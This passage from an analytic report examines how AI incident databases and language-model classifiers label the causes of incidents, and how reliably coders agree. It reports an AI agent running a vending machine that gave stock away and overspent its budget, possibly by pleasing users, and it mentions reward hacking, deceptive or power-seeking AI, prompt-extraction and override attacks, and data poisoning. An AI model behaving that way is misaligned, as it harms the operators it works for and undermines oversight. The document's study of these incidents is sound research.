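The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme deals with missing evidence more openly. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, start from the fact that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. ("Open source" here means that the information is public.) Their coders therefore work from what the reports reveal towards what they must infer:

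1. Identify the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use them and general technical knowledge to infer the methods behind the system.
3. Look up incidents with the same methods, and infer the likely technical causes of the failure.

For each label, the coder attaches a supporting passage from a report, explains the reasoning and marks the label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database defines a known cause as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the failure and a potential cause as one that "probably" did.

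Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the procedure on Incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. The goal was obviously translation. Similar incidents included Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". According to one article, Facebook had moved to neural machine translation, which supports the label "neural network". According to another passage, Arabic is hard for translation software because it has so many dialects. From this, and from what experts know about languages with little training data, the coders inferred two causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

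The diagnosis is plausible, but it would fit almost any mistranslation from Arabic, and none of the quoted passages describes Facebook's training data. A coder using the three causes would have the same difficulty, because the incident is misgeneralization if the man's wording was unlike the training data, but belongs under "other" if the software was generally unreliable at translating Arabic. GMF also records only technical causes, so it has no label for the decision to arrest someone over a machine translation.

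In the first exercise, researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise coded 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes, a good reason to doubt that one label per incident is enough. Of all the labels, 48.68 per cent were known and 51.32 per cent potential. These figures include labels for goals, which are easy to identify. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which about 49 were for goals. If all the goals were known, only about 39 per cent of the labels for methods and causes were known.

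GMF has since grown, and the AI Incident Database now lists "generalization failure" as the most common known cause, with 68 incidents, and as a potential cause in another 24. These figures probably don't measure misgeneralization, because the label may often mean only that the system got a case wrong. An outsider can see that a car failed to recognise a pedestrian but cannot inspect the images it learned from, so coders will be most confident about labels that describe a visible failure. "Limited dataset", for example, is the most common potential cause, with 26 incidents, but is not among the five most common known causes.

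### Incidents involving generative AI

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found far more malicious use. They combined the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, leaving out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They report that two of them practised coding on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and met periodically to settle every disagreement. The coders recorded every failure that contributed to an incident, so the groups in the table overlap.

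| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); failure to comply with contextual norms (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor training data (25) |
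| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6); lack of transparency about limits (3) |

Malicious use contributed to 40 per cent of the incidents. Most of these involved deepfakes, including impersonations of executives to defraud their companies, false stories about politicians, and pornographic images of people who had not consented.

Most of the 639 incidents in an earlier analysis, which covered all kinds of AI, were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their result to generative AI itself. Their data give this some support, since malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, while hallucination was prominent among systems that produce text. A cloned voice is also much easier to use for fraud than a faulty résumé filter. But the earlier analysis used language models rather than people to classify the incidents, so some of the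 contrast may come from this difference in method.

Allowing several labels per incident preserved information that a single label would have lost. When a lawyer files a document containing cases that a chatbot invented, Li and colleagues record both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required the chatbot to invent the cases and the lawyer not to check them.

Many incidents in the table also fit none of the three causes. In most of the 86 cases of problematic data collection and use, developers gathered personal or copyrighted material without permission, and the systems themselves may not have misbehaved. The 80 incidents of "undisclosed or unwelcome use" include students cheating and organisations replacing human artists with generated pictures. These users act deliberately but may not mean to harm anyone. If a coder counted all 80 as malicious, the malicious share could rise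 to as much as 56 per cent.

### Incidents involving children

The largest hand-coded sample is more recent and much less dominated by malicious use. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, researchers collected 1,331 incidents in which a person under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of these, the AIAAIC Repository 141 and the AIID 47. Two researchers labelled each incident independently and then resolved their disagreements. Because they recorded only the most proximal failure for each incident, the counts add up to the total:

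- Human, organisational and contextual failures in deployment: 779 incidents (59 per cent). The largest labels are violation of contextual norms (398), breaches of regulation or governance rules (227), and overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design (146).
- Misuse or abuse: 297 incidents (22 per cent), of which 228 are malicious use.
- Model behaviour or technical failure: 196 incidents (15 per cent), including 128 general failures of reliability and 47 hallucinations.
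- Privacy and data handling: 59 incidents (4 per cent).

The researchers treat these figures as provisional, because agreement between the coders on the type of failure was only moderate.

"Violation of contextual norms" is an especially broad label, covering incidents such as Snapchat's chatbot My AI discussing age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. If Snap gave the chatbot no rule against this, the cause could be misspecification. If there was a rule, the fault lies in the chatbot's failure to apply it. Many of the 779 incidents may therefore have one of the three causes, but readers can't tell which from the label.

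The share of incidents attributed to malicious use also depends on how coders separate it from violation of contextual norms. Of the 447 incidents involving sexualisation and sexual exploitation, the coders attributed 138 to violation of contextual norms and 100 to malicious use. Counting all 138 as malicious use would raise its share of the whole sample from 17 to about 27 per cent.

Three cases in the study show how coders choose a single label. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to make fake nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs, then shared them. The coders chose malicious use. They also noted that the app did not restrict depictions of identifiable minors, but they did not count this toward the label. The label is reasonable because the students made the images deliberately, but it draws attention to them rather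 than to the company that sold the app. CSET would class an app made for this purpose as harm by design, which puts the developer at fault as well.

The second case concerns a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a several-month relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. The coders chose "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". They noted as contributing failures that the service did not direct him to help when he showed signs of self-harm and that it offered emotionally intimate conversation to a minor. The harm could occur without any single message breaking a safety rule. Nobody appears to have intended the harm, so a coder using the three causes would have to decide whether the system was doing what its designers had asked. If the designers wanted an emotionally engaging companion and set no adequate limits for minors, the cause is probably misspecification,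 though offering such a product to a fourteen-year-old could also count as a deployment failure.

In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders classified the incident as a "general robustness and reliability failure" and listed the lack of human confirmation before an armed response as a contributing factor. Yet the researchers call the detector's error ordinary and attribute the incident's severity to the school's procedure for responding to alerts.

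The rule of choosing the most proximal failure does not clearly produce this label. The missing human check came after the detector's error, so it was closer to the handcuffing. Similarly, the missing response to signs of self-harm may have been closer to the boy's death than the design of the persona was. "Proximal" could mean closest in time or most directly responsible, and the coders seem to have leaned towards the second meaning. If it meant closest in time, both cases might count as failures of oversight, and the school incident would then move from model behaviour to deployment.

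### Comparing the samples

The table gives each study's closest measure of malicious use. GMF is absent because it records technical causes and not intent.

| Study | Incidents in the sample | Causes or intents per incident | Closest measure of malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 92, all those in the AIID in 2021 | One | 8 (9%) with some malicious intent |
| CSET's first taxonomy | 100 from the AIID | One for intent | 4 (4%) deliberate or expected |
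| Li and colleagues | 499 involving generative AI | Several | 198 (40%) |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | 1,331 involving children | One | 228 (17%) |

Malicious use accounts for a minority of incidents in every sample, even the one containing only generative AI incidents. This is fairly good evidence that remedies aimed only at malicious users would not address most *reported* incidents. The remaining incidents may not be mostly technical failures, however, since deployment failures outnumber failures of model behaviour by four to one in the study of children.

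None of the samples can be used to estimate how the other incidents divide between misspecification and misgeneralization. CSET's "specification" label covers both, GMF's "generalization failure" may describe a symptom rather than a cause, and the two recent studies use labels such as "hallucination" and "reliability failure" that fit either cause or neither. A better codebook would help, but coders would still lack the evidence about objectives and training conditions needed to apply it.

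The percentages for malicious use (9 per cent in 2021, 40 per cent in 2025 and 17 per cent in 2026) do not establish a trend, because the studies sampled different systems and victims, drew on different databases and defined intent differently. The number of labels allowed per incident also affects the percentages. A coder who can record every contributing cause will list malicious use in some incidents where a coder limited to one label would choose another cause.

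Even with identical coding, a change in the mix of systems could look like a change in behaviour. Suppose that 40 per cent of generative AI incidents and 8 per cent of all others are malicious, and that these rates stay constant. If generative AI accounts for 10 per cent of the incidents in a database, about 11 per cent of all incidents are malicious. If generative AI's share grows to 60 per cent, the malicious share rises to about 27 per cent.

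A trend is easier to defend within one study, where the same codebook applies to every year. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that incidents of malicious use involving children increase sharply from the early 2020s and accelerate between 2023 and 2025. But violations of contextual norms also increase, and become the most prominent failure in the later years. The number of reported malicious incidents clearly grew, but this alone does not establish that malicious use became a larger share of the total.

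## Whole databases coded by language models

People code incidents slowly, and their samples go out of date as databases grow. A language model can label a whole database under one set of instructions, then start again when the instructions change. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does this for the AIID and has labelled 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

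### How the tracker labels an incident

Simon Mylius built the tracker while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A company called Arcola AI now runs it. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original procedure, which used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet:

1. The tool gathers all the AIID's reports on an incident.
2. The model summarises the incident, lists the reported harms, and chooses a risk domain, a narrower subdomain and three causal labels.
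3. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings.
4. The tool stores a short justification for each label and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information.

The causal labels come from the MIT AI Risk Repository:

- *Entity* is the main cause of the harm: a human, an AI system or something else. "AI" covers harm from the system's own decisions or actions, including generating harmful content. "Human" covers malicious design, improper use and poor choices of training data.
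- *Intent* records whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing* records whether the harm arose before or after deployment.

The stored justifications make mistakes easier to find by showing which facts the model relied on, but they add no evidence about the incident.

In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) relabelled every incident up to number 1116 and added three fields: possible causes, ambiguities and alternative interpretations. But its published percentages still use the single labels, and the model must assign each incident exactly one domain even when two fit equally well.

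### Counts for 988 incidents

The AI Incident Database publishes the tracker's labels for 988 incidents, a little over half of the incidents it now holds. It gives totals for the five largest domains, and subtracting these from the overall total gives a combined figure for the other two.

| Risk domain | Examples of what it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks | 283 (29%) |
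| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, systems pursuing their own goals | 261 (26%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, harmful content | 219 (22%) |
| Misinformation | False information that a system spreads inadvertently | 109 (11%) |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 76 (8%) |
| Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms | Overreliance, job losses, energy use | 40 (4%) |

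The model labeled the entity as "AI" in 699 incidents, "human" in 281 and "other" in 8. It labeled the intent as "unintentional" in 560, "intentional" in 416 and "other" in 12. It placed 958 incidents after deployment, so the timing label barely distinguishes one incident from another. A bad objective chosen during development usually causes harm after release, as does a criminal's misuse of a sound product.

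The model labelled at least 127 incidents as both intentional and caused by AI, a combination readers might not expect. It labelled 416 incidents intentional, but only 281 incidents have a human as the main cause, and "Other" accounts for at most 8 more.

The intent label does not specify whose goal the harm served, so this result does not mean that AI systems set out to do harm in one incident out of eight. When a scammer uses a deepfake of a finance minister to sell a fake investment, "AI" is a defensible label for entity because an AI system generated the harmful content. "Intentional" is also right because the deception was an expected outcome of the scammer's goal. The same two labels could describe a surveillance system that tracks people as its owner intended.

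The total for human-caused incidents is also surprisingly small. It is slightly lower than the number of incidents involving malicious actors, even though it should also include incidents caused by careless users and by developers who chose poor training data. Either the model coded AI as the main cause of many malicious incidents, or it coded a human as the main cause of very few of the other 705.

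The estimate of malicious use therefore depends on which label a researcher picks. The "intentional" label alone gives 42 per cent, and requiring both "human" and "intentional" gives at most 28 per cent. The malicious-actors domain gives 29 per cent and is probably the best of the three, because it is at least defined by malicious use. But its fraud subdomain includes plagiarism by students, and it leaves out attacks on AI systems, which are classed under privacy and security.

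The other oddity is in the domain for system failures. "Lack of capability or robustness" accounts for 253 of its 261 incidents. If the domain and subdomain labels are consistent, at most 8 incidents, under 1 per cent of the total, remain for the other four subdomains:

- AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values
- AI possessing dangerous capabilities
- lack of transparency or interpretability
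- AI welfare and rights

The first of these comes closest in the scheme to the two technical causes. Its definition mentions both goal misgeneralization and reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. It therefore combines a generalization fault with a specification fault, and the model almost never uses it.

That doesn't show that either cause is rare. The phrase "pursuing its own goals" and the definition's references to deception and seeking power suggest something more dramatic than most faulty products. A résumé filter that learned a bias from its training data would probably go under discrimination. A car that fails in unfamiliar weather would go under lack of robustness, along with a car that drives badly everywhere.

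The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* illustrates the problem. In late 2025 an agent built on Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It repeatedly set prices to zero, approved inappropriate purchases and lost more than its initial budget. The tracker's labels are "AI", "unintentional", "post-deployment" and "lack of capability or robustness". The agent may just have been bad at business. But if it had learned in training to please the people it talked to, and kept doing so when they wanted free stock, the cause would be misgeneralization. If its instructions allowed a price of zero, the cause would be misspecification.

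The model may sometimes have had almost no information to work with. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 85* concerns a 2020 Guardian opinion piece, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3, that included threats to destroy humankind. CSET's coders called it a specification problem. The tracker lists it under the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", with "other" for all three causal labels. The AIID has since downgraded the record to an issue, and the only report now attached to it is a notice listing downgraded records. If the model read only that notice, "other" was a sensible answer for the causal labels, but it still had to choose a subdomain.

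### The growing share of malicious incidents

Malicious use accounted for a minority of incidents in all the hand-coded samples but a majority in the tracker's figures for 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35 per cent of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57 per cent of those reported in 2025. System failures account for 22 per cent overall. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a subdomain that also includes humiliating or sexual images of real people.

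The overview is undated, but its figures imply a total of about 1,220 incidents. The AIID reached that size around October 2025, so the 57 per cent figure probably excludes the last months of the year.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current overview ranks the domains without giving percentages. Malicious actors still come first, followed by system failures, and about half of all incidents are classed as intentional. Some individual labels seem to have changed since the earlier figures. The share of incidents labelled "high risk" in the tracker under the European Union's AI Act fell from 35 to 26 per cent. With a total of 1,600 incidents, 26 per cent is about 416, slightly fewer than the earlier figures imply, even though the tracker had grown by nearly 400 incidents. Either almost none of the new incidents were high risk, or old ones were relabelled.

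The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) announced a full relabelling with a newer model and revised instructions. This followed a pilot on only ten incidents, in which models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other.

Under the current version of the labels, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. The shares of intentional incidents and of incidents attributed to humans also rose every year, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents.

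The most obvious explanation is that generative tools made some kinds of harm much easier to cause. Before 2023, the systems most often named in the AIID included autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Using the tracker's data, Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious actors rose eightfold from 2022, while deepfakes became more convincing and easier to make. Technical progress can therefore push the two largest domains in opposite directions, since better vision systems detect cyclists more reliably and better video generators help swindlers.

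Fraudsters also use one method to cause many similar incidents. In early 2026 Atherton called deepfake-enabled fraud a "default business model". Fraudsters make a fake video of a politician or celebrity endorsing an investment, advertise it on a social network, and lead victims through a series of links to transfer money. They can cheaply change the face and the language. Five of the 108 incidents that the AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026 used Elon Musk's name or likeness.

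How editors count these scams affects the malicious share. One investment fraud, called "Quantum AI", has operated in many countries since about 2020. Atherton describes work to make Incident 1236 its central record, but a deepfake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys from the same network also has its own incident number. If editors merged all such cases, the malicious share would fall without any change in the amount of fraud. Editors face the same choice with a robotaxi company's repeated failures, but the AIID has far more scams to merge.

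Changes in what people submit and what editors look for are another possible explanation. The AIID still constantly refines its criteria for admitting incidents, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). Between February and April 2026, Atherton searched news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. He found many medical scams from 2024 and at least one from 2023. Between May and July, he did the same for Kosovo, after reports of manipulated media around its election.

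These searches cannot explain the 57 per cent, which the tracker appears to have published months earlier, but they mean the figures for past years are still changing. Many of the additions were old scams, which would raise the malicious share for 2023 and 2024 and make the later increase look less steep. Earlier editorial choices may also have favoured fraud, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

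Atherton's own groupings give a rough idea of the share of malicious use in 2026, though they sort incidents by theme rather than cause. Scams, political influence operations and synthetic sexual abuse together account for 49 of the 109 incidents added from February to April (45 per cent) and 64 of the 148 added from May to July (43 per cent). Some of the political incidents are chatbots' mistakes, and some malicious incidents appear under other headings, such as cybersecurity. Still, the figures suggest that malicious use remains a very large part of the incidents added, though perhaps not a growing one.

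The falling share of capability failures doesn't mean that AI systems fail less often, since reports of fraud may simply have grown faster.

### RiskNet

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract and label events from news archives, which contain many more events than the AIID. Their software filtered 683 million records down to 5.35 million that concerned AI. A language model then identified about 777,000 reports of AI risk, of which 264,776 described a specific event in enough detail to match it with other reports.

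Another model judged which reports described the same event. The software added a report to a group only if the model matched it with every report already there, because a looser rule had merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. The strict rule produced 54,386 incidents, but it sometimes splits one event into several. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. If it splits events at the same rate throughout, the true number is closer to 40,000. Heavily reported events are the most likely to be split, because each new report must match so many others, so these events may be counted several times.

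RiskNet uses the tracker's three causal dimensions, with two options for each: AI or human, intentional or unintentional, before or after deployment. It also uses the MIT domains, but an incident can belong to more than one. Experts checked and corrected a model's labels for 2,285 incidents. Zhang and colleagues used four fifths of these to train a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which then labelled the whole collection.

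On the remaining fifth, the trained model chose the right entity 80 per cent of the time and the right intent 78 per cent. Its 94 per cent accuracy for timing means little, because a model can score highly by answering "post-deployment" almost every time. Its F1 score for timing, which combines how many of a label's true cases a model finds with how often it is right when it uses the label, was only 0.34. High accuracy with such a low F1 score usually means that the model handles the common label well and the rare ones badly.

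The following table compares RiskNet's subdomains with the tracker's labels for the 988 AIID incidents. Any subdomain outside RiskNet's six most frequent must have a share below 5.9 per cent, the share of the sixth.

| Subdomain | AIID incidents | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 25.6% | 19.8% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | 11.8% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11.6% | Below 5.9% |
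| False or misleading information | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | Below 5.9% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.6% | 18.2% |

Lack of capability or robustness is the most common category in both collections. RiskNet's two listed malicious subdomains, fraud and cyberattacks, add up to about 30 per cent, close to the 29 per cent for all malicious actors in the AIID. But cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are about 30 times as common in RiskNet as in the AIID, while fraud is much less common.

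The sources probably explain much of the difference. About two thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, and most of the rest come from English-language news sites. The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository together supply about 2 per cent. RiskNet also records whether a harm was realised or only potential, so it may include warnings about cyberattacks that the AIID would class as issues. News about military uses of AI could add to the same subdomain.

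Labelling errors may also explain some of the difference. The model's F1 for subdomains was 0.58 when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the labels, and 0.37 when they gave each subdomain equal weight. Labels this unreliable make the exact percentages hard to trust, but random errors alone are unlikely to raise a subdomain's share of incidents from 0.6 to 18 per cent.

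## How often coders agree

The available studies measure agreement on related labels, such as the kind of failure, the severity of the harm or the presence of an attacker, but not on the three causes themselves. Most of their kappas and alphas lie between about 0.55 and 0.9. By Krippendorff's limits, most of these labels support tentative conclusions at best.

### People coding the same incidents

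*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, has the most relevant figures because its coders labelled each incident by type of failure as well as category of harm. Two of them independently labelled a random 150 of the 1,331 incidents before discussing any. Alpha was 0.73 for category of harm and 0.67 for type of failure. When a report did not confirm any harm, the coders also marked whether it described a plausible worst case. Kappa for this yes-or-no label was only 0.58.

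An alpha of 0.67 is at Krippendorff's lower limit. If the coders used the labels in roughly their final proportions, they would agree on about 17 per cent of incidents by chance, and this alpha would mean they agreed on about 110 of the 150. With a sample this small, alpha could be off by about 0.08 in either direction by chance, so the true figure may well be below the limit.

The coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both distinctions fall within the study's broad groups, so the totals for deployment failures and for misuse are probably more reliable than the counts within them. The misuse group contains 297 incidents, and the coders labelled 228 of them malicious. If the rest were malicious too, the malicious share of the whole sample would rise only from 17 to 22 per cent. The share could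 also be lower, if the coders mistook some careless behaviour for malice.

The coders agreed more about harm than about failures. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. News reports nearly always describe the harm, but coders often have to infer the cause, which probably explains the difference in agreement.

Coders can disagree even about how severe a harm was. In the pilot for its incident tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents, with the same instructions and no outside information. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm and chose a risk level under the EU's AI Act. The initiative measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on an ordered scale more than small ones. The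 kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for risk level. The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on only ten ratings.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of faulty measurement of AI systems, reports perfect agreement. Its author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 incidents into six classes and chose the same class every time. The engineer saw only the definitions and a description of each incident, but the descriptions could make the choice easy. For example, both coders put an error by a Waymo car in unusual lighting under gaps in the evaluation data, because the description named such a gap as the cause. A coder working from a newspaper story seldom has that help. The sample is also too small to establish that agreement is nearly perfect, since two coders who agree on only 86 per cent of incidents would still match on all 20 about 5 per cent of the time.

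### Comparing language models with people

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compares a language model with several people rather than with a single answer key. Three people and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries involving autonomous vehicles. Four people and the same model did this for a question about chatbots. Each coder answered "true", "false" or "indeterminate" on whether the incident involved the right subject, such as an autonomous vehicle, and on whether it involved the right event, such as an injury. An incident was a full match only if both answers were "true". The table gives the average kappas.

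| Topic and judgement | People with one another | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle injuries: subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicle injuries: event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicle injuries: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on full matches more than they agreed with one another, but it agreed with them much less on the event in the vehicle incidents than they did with one another. This is probably because "false" and "indeterminate" both mean no full match, so a disagreement between those two answers doesn't count as a disagreement about full matches. The model had instructions to prefer "indeterminate" when in doubt, and people may have been more willing to answer "false".

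Each average comes from only three to six pairs of coders, so the researchers call the exercise a sanity check. One person agreed perfectly with the model about the chatbots, and the researchers suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels. Without that pair, the model's average for full matches falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the figure for people. The researchers ran only one model, and only once, so the results do not show whether another model or a second run would agree with people equally well.

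The evidence for the MIT tracker is weaker still. Based on spot checks, Mylius reported in April 2025 that about 20 per cent of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few ratings were much further off. He gave no error rate for the causal labels and said a further study would examine the quality of the analysis.

That validation has not been published in full. The MIT AI Risk Initiative planned a larger study to follow its June 2026 pilot, and it still says on the tracker's main page that no systematic validation is complete. On its page of incidents by year, however, the initiative describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts, and promises an article.

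This comparison favours the models more than it appears to. The pilot compared each model's labels with those the two reviewers settled on after discussion, but compared the reviewers' labels with each other. Suppose each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the settled labels are always right. Both reviewers will be right on 64 per cent of incidents, and they will agree on at most 68 per cent. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time would therefore score higher than the reviewers, although it would make 50 per cent more errors than either of them.

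In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model judged which of 171 work tasks were involved in each of 286 incidents. Its kappa with the consensus of two researchers was 0.76, below the human baseline set by the researchers' independent annotations. Most of its errors were tasks that sounded plausible but belonged to a different sector. A model asked for a cause could make the same kind of mistake by giving one that is typical of such systems but unsupported by the incident report.

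### Language models coding the same incidents

In ROGUE-AI, a study of agent incidents, Wang and colleagues had two models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, label reports on six dimensions. Kappa ranged from 0.65, for whether a decision by the agent caused the harm, to 0.88, for the type of attacker, if any. The models disagreed on at least one dimension in 134 (53 per cent) of the 252 incidents that both had labelled. A rate this high can occur even when agreement on each dimension is good, because six labels offer six chances to disagree. If the models agreed on 88 per cent of incidents on each dimension, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would still disagree on at least one dimension in about 54 per cent of incidents.

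Some of the disputes may come from random variation within one model. In the MIT pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent of the eight models tested, with an average self-consistency of 69 per cent over three runs on the same incident. The pilot used a different task and different instructions, so this figure does not directly apply here.

When the first two models disagreed, a third, GPT-5.6-luna, also chose a label, and the majority label was kept. For the 22 labels on which all three models differed, a further model pass applied the tie-break rules and one of the researchers made the final decision. GPT-5.6-luna then relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, without seeing the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (92 per cent), but kappa was only 0.68.

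The reason is that attackers were rare. The original labels recorded an attacker in 10 of the 72 incidents. Wang and colleagues do not print the full comparison, but only one set of whole numbers fits the figures they give:

| | Recode: attacker | Recode: no attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: attacker | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Original: no attacker | 4 | 58 | 62 |
| Total | 12 | 60 | 72 |

Chance agreement is (10/72 × 12/72) + (62/72 × 60/72), or 0.74. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.68 when calculated from unrounded figures. A coder who wrote "no attacker" for every incident would match the original labels in 62 incidents, or 86 per cent, but would have a kappa of 0. Agreement was also lower than the raw figure on the incidents that matter most for counting malicious use. At least one coder saw an attacker in 14 incidents, and they agreed on only 8 of those.

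The new root-cause labels matched the old ones in 55 of the 72 incidents (76 per cent), and kappa was 0.70, slightly higher than for attackers. Chance agreement was only about 21 per cent because there were many root causes to choose from and none was dominant. After correcting for chance, the root-cause and attacker labels were therefore about equally reliable, even though raw agreement was much higher for attackers.

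Both kappas may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.6-luna had already broken ties on disputed labels and would probably label many of those cases the same way again.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used language models to sort a much larger collection of incidents. They help lead a project at OWASP, a software security nonprofit, in which experts rank the main risks of software built on language models, and they wanted to compare that ranking with real incidents. Versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. Of these incidents, 342 came from the AIAAIC Repository and the rest came from databases of software vulnerabilities.

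The models disagreed most clearly over whether to label incidents as misinformation, use of AI as a weapon, or attacks that get around safety measures through images, audio or video. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation, for example, fits all three. The models also confused attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions with attacks that override them, and confused the poisoning of training data with weaknesses in the stores of numerical data that models search.

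These confusions affect the counts because incidents move into whichever category a model tends to assign. When Lambros and Wilson checked the labels by hand, about 93 per cent of the incidents filed under prompt injection belonged there, compared with 13 per cent for the data-store category. They also applied the scheme to 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and reproduced only 26 per cent of the labels.

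### Why coders disagree

Coders have to guess when reports lack detail. Paeth and colleagues point out that the AIID has separate entries for crashes involving the same models of car, often without technical details to distinguish them. One car may have braked unexpectedly on a highway while another misread a stop sign, but a coder can't label that difference if nobody reported it. Mylius also traced some of the widest disagreements over severity to sparse or inconsistent reports. Coders in these cases need either more evidence or permission to answer "unknown", since clearer definitions won't help.

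Vague categories cause disagreement even when the facts are clear, and they are the easiest source of disagreement to reduce. At first, four of the eight models in the MIT pilot agreed with the human consensus on the EU risk level less often than chance would predict. The initiative added five clarifications to the instructions, and the best model then matched or exceeded the human baseline. Because the incidents and the model had not changed, the wording must have caused much of the disagreement. The size of the improvement is doubtful, however, because the initiative wrote the clarifications after examining errors on the same ten incidents it used to test them.

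When an incident has several true causes, coders can understand it the same way and still choose different labels. For example, the two categories that Lambros and Wilson's models confused may both be correct, because attackers often extract a system's hidden instructions to write a better attack that overrides them. Letting coders record both categories would remove this disagreement. A tie-breaking rule would also make coders agree, but only because they followed the same convention. Some of the agreement on root causes in the ROGUE-AI study comes from such a rule.

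Disagreements about intent are harder to resolve. Someone who shares a humiliating fake picture as a joke has acted deliberately, but coders may disagree about whether they meant harm, or whether it is enough that the harm was obvious. This is probably why improper and malicious use were so hard to separate in the study of children. Wang and colleagues' attacker label avoids part of the problem because it records who attacked the agent and by what route. A scheme for all incidents could record in separate fields whether the person acted deliberately and whether they wanted the harm.

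None of the studies measures how much disagreement comes from each source. Researchers could find out by coding the same incidents several times, adding an investigator's findings in one round, clearer definitions in another, and the option of several labels in a third. Even this would leave out disagreement over whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, a question that Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved. The existing results leave it out too, because the coders worked from incidents that somebody else had already separated.

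### Why agreement is not accuracy

Wang and colleagues found a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Coders relying on that headline could have agreed with each other that the agent was responsible and still been wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. Another 2 records conflicted with their sources.

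Shared assumptions can also make coders agree more often. For example, if a codebook requires coders to treat harm as unintentional whenever a report doesn't mention motive, their agreement will rise even though they know no more about anyone's motive.

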